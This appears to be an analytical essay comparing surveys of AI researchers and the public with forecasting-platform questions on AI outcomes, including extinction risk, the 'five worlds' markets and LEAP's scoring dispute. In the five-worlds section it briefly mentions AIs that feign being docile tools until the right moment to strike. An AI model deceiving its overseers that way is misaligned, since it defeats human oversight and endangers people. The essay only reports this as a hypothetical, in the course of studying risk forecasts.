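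In an experiment, Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rate the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and the data were too weak to show that any of the warnings had an effect. This is at most limited evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of scepticism, because a few minutes' reading doesn't make someone familiar with a field and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

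Many AI researchers think people worry about AI largely because they misunderstand it. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet 58% of respondents to the same survey gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. If the 671 were typical of all respondents, at least one in eight gave both answers, so even researchers who think the public misunderstands AI may have serious worries of their own.

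Field's respondents also had different dangers in mind. One wrote that the pressing risk was unethical companies rather than an evil AI, and another worried about slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Someone worried about companies might want stricter laws, while fear of losing control of AI might lead someone to want more technical research. As Grace noted about the 2016 answers, respondents who give disaster a high probability don't necessarily support safety research, because they may think the situation is hopeless.

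## What do experts say when surveys offer them different categories?

In surveys that ask whether AI will do more good than harm, slightly more than half of AI experts say it will. Experts asked how large AI's effects will be by 2040, whether good or bad, most often compare AI to electricity. About 3% of researchers name existential risk when they can name any worry. These answers are all newer than the latest five-category results, from October 2023, but they can't replace those results because the questions measure different things.

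### More good than harm

In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as much of each, and 9% saw more risks. The team combines the first two groups and reports that 87% of researchers think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. One could just as accurately combine the last two and report that 42% think the risks are at least as great as the benefits.

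In two other surveys, people predicted AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The Pew Research Center published one in April 2025, after surveying 1,013 AI experts and a separate sample of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the other, which was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were very accurate in past forecasting tournaments).

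| Survey | Date | Experts giving the positive answer | Public giving the positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | June–July 2024 | 54% | question not put to the public |
| Pew | published April 2025 | 56% | 17% |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | 57.5% (superforecasters 69.8%) | 42% |

The three expert figures are within four points of each other even though the organisers recruited their experts in different ways, which is mildly reassuring about each sample. The two figures for the public are 25 points apart. Growing enthusiasm for AI between the surveys is unlikely to explain the gap, because Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that more Americans expected AI to do harm than good in their daily lives. LEAP's public participants answer repeated surveys about AI, so they may be more interested in it than most people.

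The 20-year limit also affects what the LEAP experts were judging, because their forecasts stop at 2046. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. (LEAP counts AI as AGI only if it beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost.) Many experts were therefore predicting the effects of AI that falls short of AGI, while ESPAI's respondents had to assume HLMI. An expert could also reasonably expect AI's effects to be good for those 20 years and disastrous later.

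Weighing risks against benefits is also different from predicting an impact. Suppose Chloe, another invented researcher, gives a 95% chance to a pleasant future that she values at +10 and a 5% chance to a catastrophe that she values at −1,000. If LEAP asks what impact she predicts, she can honestly say "positive", since that is by far the likeliest result. If the London team asks her to weigh the two sides, she might multiply each value by its probability:

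benefits: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

risks: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

She would then say that the risks outweigh the benefits. Few respondents do this calculation, but the wording of the London question, unlike a request for a prediction, encourages people to consider how bad the worst case would be.

### What the middle answer hides

A person who sees about as much benefit as risk may expect a lot of both or very little of either. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard that grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their pattern of answers about risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw high risks and high benefits. Only 0.2% were indifferent. Among the public, 21% were ambivalent and 3% indifferent. So AI scientists who pick a middle answer probably expect a lot of both far more often than they expect little to happen.

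An overall rating can also hide mixed expectations about particular effects. In LEAP, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems and 58.3% thought it would make them better at making difficult decisions, but 68.4% expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Since 57.5% predicted a positive impact overall, at least 26% (57.5 + 68.4 − 100) must have predicted both a positive overall impact and worse relationships. ESPAI's "on balance good" category presumably also covers many such mixed expectations.

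Researchers and the public agree more about AI's harms than their overall verdicts suggest. The London team asked researchers to choose from lists of possible positive and negative effects taken from a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed widely over benefits, with 36% of the public saying that they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. Answers to a question about the overall balance of benefits and harms would show that the public is more pessimistic, but not that much of this pessimism comes from doubt about the benefits.

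### How big, without good or bad

Nate Silver, a writer and statistician known for election forecasts, devised the Technological Richter Scale to rank technologies by how much they affect society. The original Richter scale gives the size of an earthquake, whether it destroys a city or shakes an empty desert. Silver's scale likewise leaves out whether a technology's effects are good or bad. It has ten levels, and LEAP's panelists divided their probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. These are the average answers from April and May 2026, with the bottom row calculated by subtraction:

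| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, at level 7 | 30% | 34.5% |

Experts gave AI a 70% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity by 2040, and about a one-in-three chance of mattering at least as much as farming.

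The Forecasting Research Institute had first asked this question in LEAP in the summer of 2025, so it could compare the same people's answers about nine months apart. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities they gave. Someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 9 has an expected level of 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

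A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, but individual answers moved in both directions. Of the participants, 15% raised their expected level by more than one, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Some of the large moves are probably noise, because few people can remember how they spread their probability nine months earlier. With a new sample each time, researchers couldn't have separated these individual changes from the modest rise in the average.

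The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely also rose, from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. By itself this doesn't prove that they expected more of AI, since some could have switched from a higher level. The direction is clearer among superforecasters, because the level they most often thought most likely rose from 7 to 8.

These answers may already be too low. The same panelists forecast results on a test by the evaluator METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. The median expert expected the best system at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Forecasters who underestimate the next few months of progress may also underestimate AI's effects by 2040, although performance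 on a coding test is only loosely related to social change.

### Catastrophe and plenty on the same level

The scale's weakness for judging outcomes is easy to see by sorting a few invented futures twice, once by level and once by ESPAI's categories:

| The world in 2040 | Level | Outcome category |
|---|---|---|
| AI has ended most disease and tripled the income of the poorest | 9 | Extremely good |
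| Terrorists have used AI to design a plague that killed two billion people | 9 | Extremely bad |
| AI has given everyone a long, free and interesting life | 10 | Extremely good |
| AI systems have wiped out humanity | 10 | Extremely bad |
| AI has brought great wealth and great repression, in roughly equal measure | 9 | More or less neutral |
| AI is a handy tool that most people hardly notice | 7 | More or less neutral |

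Someone certain of the first future and someone certain of the second would give LEAP the same answers. In the last two rows, ESPAI's middle category combines a transformed world with one much like today's, while the Technological Richter Scale separates them.

LEAP's answers do set an upper limit on the probability the experts could have given to catastrophe. If any extremely bad outcome would be at level 9 or 10, their average probability of one by 2040 can't be more than 24 + 11 = 35%. It could be as low as zero, depending on what share of those very high-impact futures they think would be terrible. If they thought that share was a quarter, the probability would be about 9% (0.35 × 0.25).

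Surveys could collect that missing share by asking respondents how likely the effects are to be good at each level they consider possible, though this would make the form longer. LEAP instead uses separate questions for catastrophes and for the pace of AI progress (slow, moderate or rapid).

### One greatest worry

The London team also asked its respondents an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team created the categories after collecting the answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 topics, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. After automated sorting proved unhelpful, the team sorted all 3,718 answers by hand, assigning up to three topics to each. The percentages in the resulting table add up to about 137%, so the average answer covered roughly 1.4 topics, although the question was about "one thing".

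| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam sorted most of the answers and found them far more varied and down-to-earth than talk of extinction had suggested. That description is fair, but the conclusion about existential risk goes too far, because the survey question reveals only what worries each researcher most, and someone can be seriously concerned about a danger without ranking it first.

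Suppose a hundred researchers all give "extremely bad" a 5% chance, and all are certain that AI will flood the internet with misinformation. Every one of them might name misinformation in answer to the open question. Then 0% would name existential risk, while the median probability of "extremely bad" in a five-category question would be 5%. These answers are consistent, because a researcher can consider misinformation the biggest worry and still think an extremely bad outcome is possible.

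The Quinnipiac poll found this pattern among the American public. In the poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. If the poll had asked only for the greatest worry, it might not have recorded most of that 73%'s concern about human survival.

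Experts who think disaster fairly likely probably also often name something else. In the 2023 ESPAI, one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" at least a 25% chance. If the London respondents held similar views, at least two thirds of those who thought disaster this likely ((10 − 3.4) ÷ 10) gave an answer that the team did not count under existential risk. Some of them may have been describing the same fear in other words. The example answer for "disempowerment" is about humanity losing its agency as AI systems become more capable, which is close to the outcome in ESPAI's extinction questions. Karanam notes that more people worried about the control or alignment of future AI, meaning whether it will do what humans want, than about existential risk itself.

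The ranking therefore depends on how the team grouped the answers. If nobody's answer fell under both topics, merging "existential risk" with "alignment and control" would give 7.4% and fourth place, just above jobs. Merging the various kinds of misuse would put misuse even further ahead, with nearly a quarter of all answers. An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, but the organisers still have to sort those answers into categories before they can publish percentages.

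"Misuse" is also a vague topic. According to Karanam, few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind or who would be responsible. A researcher worried about students cheating and one worried about someone making a pandemic pathogen at home could both have written that AI might fall into the wrong hands.

### Do probability surveys hide diversity?

O'Donovan and colleagues complain that ESPAI hides researchers' uncertainty and diversity. This fits an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed, and they see their own results as support for that idea. They would rather ask researchers to reflect on their own field than treat them as forecasters. As an example of this approach, they cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76%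 said that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

But "unlikely" is a forecast too, expressed in a word instead of a number. The London survey also asked researchers whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. Agreeing amounts to giving AGI a probability of 100%, and researchers who thought AGI had an 80% chance had no answer choice that said so. Asking for percentages would have shown more of the researchers' uncertainty on this question.

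The London team's case is stronger on the variety of people's concerns. The open question showed that some AI researchers worry most about hype, energy use or the loss of their own skills, which no set of five percentages could have revealed. ESPAI's outcome question instead measures how likely researchers think very bad outcomes are.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace defends asking experts for guesses. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and a survey can show that this is false even if its numbers are poor forecasts. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding to regulate a technology or speed it up is a bet on what it will do. She doesn't claim the guesses are accurate, and she recommends treating them as rough estimates. That seems a reasonable use, and it requires much less of respondents than the "privileged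 access" to the future that the London team objects to.

### Whose sample is better?

Grace also criticises the London survey's methods. She gives its response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023, while the London team gives it as 7.6%. They are counting different people:

| | London, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 18,459 |
| Started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 2,778 (15%) |
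| Reached the end | 5,318 (5.3%) | 14% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Payment | none | $50 |
| Reminders | two | at least four |

The share of people who started ESPAI was about twice as high as for the London survey, and the share who finished was more than two and a half times as high. London's larger number of respondents doesn't make up for this, because a larger sample reduces random error but can't correct for any difference in views between the people who finished and the 95% who didn't.

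Grace also points out that the London team left out about 20% of completed surveys (1,058 of 5,318). According to the team's paper, it analysed only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. Assuming missing consent explains all the exclusions, they would distort the results only if people who skip consent boxes have unusual opinions about AI.

Her October 2025 complaint that the London team had not been open about how it chose its population has less force now that the team's March 2026 paper describes the selection. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed a random sample. This reached a broader group than ESPAI, which surveyed people who had published at leading venues. The broader group included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists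 who study it. They may account for some of the difference between the surveys, because they have less reason to think about machines that outdo humans at everything.

AI Impacts compared the people who replied to ESPAI with those who didn't. The London team doesn't report doing this for its survey, so the 3% and the 54% are less certain than they look.

### Questions about speed

Surveys can also ask what researchers want to happen. Tech Brew (2025), a technology news outlet, reported that four in ten of the London respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Wanting faster development doesn't always mean worrying less about the dangers. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely than other respondents to want the fastest possible development, but they were also more likely than those who rejected the idea to name existential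 risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%).

Support for caution appears to have grown by November 2026, when Sandle reported a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI. A larger share of respondents supported this than rejected "as quickly as possible" in the London survey, even though it is a stronger position: someone content with the current pace could still reject "as quickly as possible". Some of the difference could come from the samples or from the word "frontier", because a researcher might want to slow the most powerful systems and speed up medical AI. But the London researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so a real change of opinion since then would not be surprising.

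## How do forecasting platforms ask about the world after AGI?

Forecasting platforms describe several possible futures, let anyone put probabilities on them, and decide years later which one came true. On two such platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, forecasts of human extinction or something similar after advanced AI have ranged from 1% to 30%. These numbers are weak evidence because nobody can collect a reward for predicting extinction, most of the questions stay open for decades or longer, and a few people can move some of the forecasts.

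### From forecasts to percentages

On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and can revise them until the question closes. According to Metaculus' FAQ, the published figure is the median of everyone's latest forecast, with newer forecasts counting for more. Metaculus scores forecasters after it "resolves" a question, meaning it decides the answer. One score, the peer score, compares each person with everyone else. In the FAQ's example, a question stays open for five days and the answer is yes. Alex, who said 80% throughout, gets a peer score of +96, while Cedar, who said 20% for four of the days, gets −106.

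Manifold is a market that runs on play money called mana. Suppose a share pays 1 mana if a particular future comes about, and now costs 0.36 mana. Manifold displays that price as a probability of 36%. A trader who thinks the future has a 50% chance expects to gain 0.14 mana per share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who stake more mana have more influence, whereas each Metaculus forecaster has only one current forecast.

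### The five worlds

Both platforms have borrowed a set of outcome categories from *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. Its format comes from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo that gave whimsical names to five possible states of affairs in complexity theory.

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam and, like nuclear power, leaves most of its promise unfulfilled. |
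| Futurama | AI changes life as much as the industrial revolution did, remains a tool, and does far more good than harm. |
| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology brings mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny, rich elite. |
| Singularia | AIs improve themselves until they far surpass humanity, and treat people as benevolent gods would. |
| Paperclipalypse | Equally powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out. |

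The essay sorts futures into the five worlds with a flowchart, and one of its questions is whether civilization will recognizably continue. The definitions of the worlds imply the rest of the flowchart. If AI progress stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle. If it doesn't and civilization recognizably continues, the result is Futurama if the change is for the better and AI-Dystopia if it isn't. If civilization as we know it ends, the result is Singularia if the outcome is good and Paperclipalypse if it is bad. The flowchart therefore separates futures by both how much changes and how good the outcome is, while ESPAI's categories cover only how good the outcome is and the Technological Richter Scale covers only the size of the change.

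It has no category for large changes that are equally good and bad, though one reader of the essay asked for one. Another reader, the physicist John Preskill, asked which category covers a world where everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it was probably Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither.

Aaronson and Barak did not put probabilities on their worlds or claim that the list was complete. They wrote that humanity could end up in a mixture of worlds or move from one to another, and that some people might call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia. That is fine for an essay. A forecasting platform has to pick a winner, so each question needed rules for doing so:

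| Question | Decision due | Who decides, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 1 January 2050 | Administrators choose the world that occurs first |
| First Manifold market | 2150 | Manifold's moderators give their opinion |
| Second Manifold market | 2150 | The market's creator picks the closest world or splits the payout, using the market's own prices as a guide |

(The "occurs first" rule comes from the FAQ, which describes a question called "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?", apparently the same one.)

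Under that rule, the correct answer would be Futurama even if AI brought a golden decade in the 2030s and then wiped out humanity in 2045. Aaronson and Barak also describe AIs that pretend to be docile tools, as in Futurama, until the right moment to strike. An administrator could then announce in good faith that Futurama had arrived when Paperclipalypse was about to follow.

### Three sets of answers

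The first column of figures below comes from Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), as of July 2025. The second comes from Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, and the last from Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*. The Manifold prices are undated, so the number of traders shows what stage each market had reached.

| World | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | First Manifold market, 77 traders | Second Manifold market, 69 traders |
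|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

The decision tree helps to locate the disagreement. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave 51.8% to the two worlds in which AI doesn't fizzle and civilization recognizably continues. Of that, 27.1 points went to the good one, and 27.1 ÷ 51.8 = 52%. The other branches work the same way:

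| Branch | Metaculus | First Manifold market | Second Manifold market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't fizzle | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| If so, civilization recognizably continues | 59% | 50% | 48% |
| If it continues, the result is good | 52% | 80% | 80% |
| If it doesn't continue, the result is good | 55% | 84% | 39% |

The two Manifold markets differ by only a few points until the last branch, where the probability that self-improving AI is kind to humanity is 84% in one market and 39% in the other. Metaculus forecasters differ from Manifold's traders mainly in being more pessimistic about the more ordinary futures. They rated AI-Dystopia almost as likely as Futurama, while Manifold's traders rated it a quarter as likely as Futurama.

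Trading in both Manifold markets was thin, so the gap between them needs no deep explanation. In the second market, the price of Paperclipalypse was 22% at 44 traders, 16% at 51, 9% at 55 and 30% at 69. Between the 51st and 55th trader, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% while only about 350 mana was traded, roughly a third of what Manifold gives a new user for free. The first market was steadier, with Paperclipalypse at 7% at both 73 and 77 traders, but a single purchase of 2,000 mana by one commenter made up about a fifth of everything traded there.

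The Metaculus forecast is harder for one person to move. By October 2025, with 245 forecasters, the forecast was 29.9% for Futurama, 26.3% for AI-Dystopia and 18.3% for Singularia. AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together made up the remaining 25.5%, down from 28.3% in July.

Metaculus has a different problem, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) pointed out a week after the question opened. Paperclipalypse, which seemed to require human extinction before 2050, was then at 11%, while another Metaculus question about human extinction from any cause before 2100 was at only 1.5%. The second event includes the first, so its probability should be at least as high. The newsletter guessed that different people had answered the two questions. The gap later widened. In October 2025, jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) had a forecast of 1% from about 1,800 people.

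A plausible explanation for the gap is that the questions drew different forecasters, since the five-worlds question attracted far fewer people, presumably people interested in AI. Partition dependence alone doesn't explain the gap, because it should raise low answers more in a yes-or-no question than in one with five worlds. Some people may also have taken Paperclipalypse to cover more than extinction, since both Manifold markets label it "extinction or similar", which could include a few survivors or a humanity that has lost all power.

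### Between "not positive" and "extinct"

In October 2025, 451 forecasters on another Metaculus question, *Will there be a positive transition…?* (2020), gave a 50% chance that the arrival of AI far smarter than humans will go well. That month, 142 Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance of extinction in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Subtracting that 2% from the 50% chance that the arrival will not go well leaves 48%, but this may not be the chance forecasters saw of a bad future with survivors.

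The first question runs until 1 January 2300, while the second asks about a single moment five years after AGI arrives. A catastrophe in the sixth year would mean the transition was not positive, but it would not make the answer to the extinction question yes. The first question's title also leaves open whether radically smarter AI will ever exist, and if it never does, there will have been no transition.

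Suppose Diego, an invented forecaster, divides the possibilities up to 2300 like this:

| Future | Diego's probability |
|---|---|
| A positive transition | 50% |
| No radically smarter AI | 10% |
| Extinction within five years of AGI | 2% |
| Extinction later | 8% |
| Humanity survives a transition that isn't positive | 30% |

Diego would answer 50% to the first question and about 2% to the second, as the two groups did. Yet he gives 30% to a bad transition that humanity survives, not the 48% we get by subtracting, and about 10% to extinction, not 2%. Other ways of dividing the probability would produce the same two answers. The actual forecasts came from two groups that may have overlapped very little, so if we treat them as one person's answers, we assume more agreement than we know exists.

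Diego's 30% covers several futures, including a permanent dictatorship and a disaster that kills billions. Related forecasts give a rough idea of how likely disasters short of extinction are. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, from any cause, compared with the 1% for extinction. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance of fewer than five billion people.

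That question belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions that mostly assume AGI has not caused extinction. By mid-2026, the extinction forecast had fallen to 1%, with 168 forecasters. The series also shows how hard it would be to judge whether an outcome was "positive", even without a disaster. In mid-2026, forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI, more than twice its recent rate, but only 40% of working-age Americans to have jobs, compared with about 60% in recent years. Such low employment could mean more leisure or widespread poverty, depending on how income is distributed.

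One Manifold question does separate good outcomes from bad ones, and its standard for a good one is very high. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, an outcome is "okay" only if it achieves at least 20% of the value that the best possible transition would have brought, and if people now alive escape death and other awful fates. Because the first condition is relative, even a wonderful future would fail it if a far better one had been possible.

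### Nobody collects after extinction

Metaculus forecasters who expect extinction can only lose points by admitting it. When a question has two forecasters, the peer score in the FAQ's example works out as

100 × (ln p − ln q),

where p is the probability a person gave to what actually happened, q is the probability the other person gave to it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction 1%, another gives it 30%, and neither changes the forecast while the question is open. If humanity survives, the cautious forecaster loses:

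100 × (ln 0.70 − ln 0.99) ≈ −35.

If humanity dies out, the same person wins about 340 points, but nobody will be alive to award them. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore enter a probability close to zero, whatever they believe the risk to be.

The FAQ says Metaculus must annul any yes-or-no question that has no clear way to resolve as no, because experienced users would notice and push their forecasts towards yes. An extinction question has the opposite problem, since it can resolve as no but never, in practice, as yes.

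The long wait for these markets to resolve also gives traders little incentive to correct prices. The description of the first Manifold market calls both 2050 and 2150 "too late for profit-seeking bets". Suppose Paperclipalypse costs 0.07 in one Manifold market and 0.30 in the other on the same day. A trader could buy it in the first for 0.07 and bet against it in the second for 0.70. Together the bets would cost 0.77 mana and pay 1 mana, provided that both markets resolve the same way. That is a guaranteed profit of 30%, but only 0.2% a year over about 124 years. If the markets paid out next month, somebody would close the gap within hours. One trader did notice the overlap and mentioned it to anyone who "cares about arbitrage in 120 years".

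Questions that stay open for a long time can also accumulate old forecasts. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms it. That is about two and a half years for the five-worlds question and 28 years for the positive-transition question, which is open from 2020 to 2300.

Someone also has to judge which outcome occurred. The FAQ advises writers to avoid matters of opinion, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor, ambiguous question. Whether AI has produced Futurama or AI-Dystopia is surely no clearer. The creator of the second Manifold market promises to try their best, but calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". Using market prices to guide the result is also circular, because traders then profit by agreeing with one another.

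### What can be said for these forecasts

If all participants cared only about the final payout, extinction would trade at close to 0%. It traded at 30% in one market, so many traders must have had other reasons. Some may want to record what they think. Others hope to sell at a profit long before 2150. When someone in the first Manifold market asked what the point of betting was, another trader answered that the perceived probability might rise. Traders who sell early don't have to wait for the market to resolve, but the price then depends on what traders expect other traders to think.

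On Metaculus, the extinction forecast does look as though scoring could have pushed it down. In October 2024, when it had 70 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. If half the forecasters gave 1% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 25%:

(13.2 − 0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.5 = 25.4%.

Some people entered high numbers even though they would probably lose points. The median doesn't show these answers, just as it doesn't show those of the most worried respondents in ESPAI. But nobody can tell how many of the 1% answers were sincere.

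Metaculus also has a track record on questions that have already resolved. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* (2024), written by someone then on Metaculus's staff, recommends basically deferring to the site's forecasts on short-term geopolitical questions. For some long-term questions, it advises readers to examine the forecasters' reasoning first, because the community has less of a track record on such questions. Its author put the chance of doom at around 60%.

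Peer scores do not solve the extinction problem, since Metaculus calculates them only after the outcome is known. Another method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters or experts will say, so organisers can pay them within weeks, without waiting for the outcome. However, a participant who expects everyone else to make the same mistake earns more by making it too.

A small Manifold market already does something similar with the five-category question. *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes…"* (DismalScientist, 2024) lets traders bet on whether ESPAI's median for "extremely bad" will rise above 5% in the next survey. In 2026 its 49 traders put the chance at 69%. Some traders argued that "next" meant the 2023 survey, whose median of exactly 5% would have made the answer no. In March 2026 the creator ruled that the unpublished 2024 results would decide.

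### Predicting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute used the same idea in its LEAP survey to make a vague question about AI progress scoreable. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI can write Pulitzer-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer on its own. The best fit can't be measured, so the panel will judge it in 2030. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress.

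On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute's report presented these figures as probabilities, as if the experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election model might predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote and has a 90% chance of winning.

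In December, a blogger called titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, worked through the consequences. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects about 86% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, about 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is

0.23 × 0.86 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.35.

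The survey scores answers by their squared error, so this expert should answer 35%, although 23% is what they believe. Running the calculation backwards shows how uncertain the meaning of a 23% answer is:

| Panelists choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panelists choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 20% | 5% |

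The two quantities are the same in the top row. This weakens another of Bouchard's examples, a question about what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a volcano has erupted. Bouchard argued that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, since the experts will all agree, but under squared-error scoring the best answer is 51%. The problem arises when the panel could be split, and people are much more likely to disagree about the pace of AI progress than about an eruption.

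Few respondents can have done such calculations. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and nothing at the end reminded respondents what to estimate. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. If most respondents misread it the same way and gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was close to the truth by accident, but nobody knows how many did.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute had already agreed to add the words "best matching", because a respondent may choose the closest of three scenarios without expecting it to come true. Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious enough that it could anchor people's answers too high. A co-author of the report replied that some people thought the slow scenario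 had already happened. AI's progress in software since then has weakened Bouchard's complaint, though less so for household robots.

The institute defended asking experts what the panel will say, because it wants to check their accuracy and can't score a private opinion. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what colleagues will say. He also thought the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, which each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that point. The disputed question was one of 18, but it was among the few about AI progress as a whole.

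titotal suggests first asking experts how likely they think each scenario is, and then asking how the panel will vote if a given scenario happens. The first answer would record what they believe, and the institute could score the second. The five-worlds markets could use the same pair of questions. A trader who pays 0.30 for Paperclipalypse might expect catastrophe, or might only expect the market's creator to be a pessimist.

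## Do sharper definitions bring experts closer together?

Exact thresholds clear up disagreements about words, but even with them, experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. In 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Months of paid debate hardly changed either group's estimates. The choice of outcome and deadline can affect the size of the disagreement more than precise definitions do. In a 2023 study of people with opposing views, the two sides' medians were 20% and 0.12% for one outcome by 2100, but 40% and 30% for a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years.

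Precise wording is best at bringing experts' answers together when they already expect the same future. The four hypothetical researchers who each put a comfortable but powerless humanity in a different category would all answer 10% if asked how likely it is that fewer than 5,000 people will survive. The survey results wouldn't show that they still disagree about how bad it is to lose self-government.

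### A tournament with exact thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. A little over half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI and other dangers. It used two thresholds:

- **Catastrophe:** more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.
- **Extinction:** the world's population falls below 5,000.

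Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities for disasters caused by AI. The last column shows the experts' median divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
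| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
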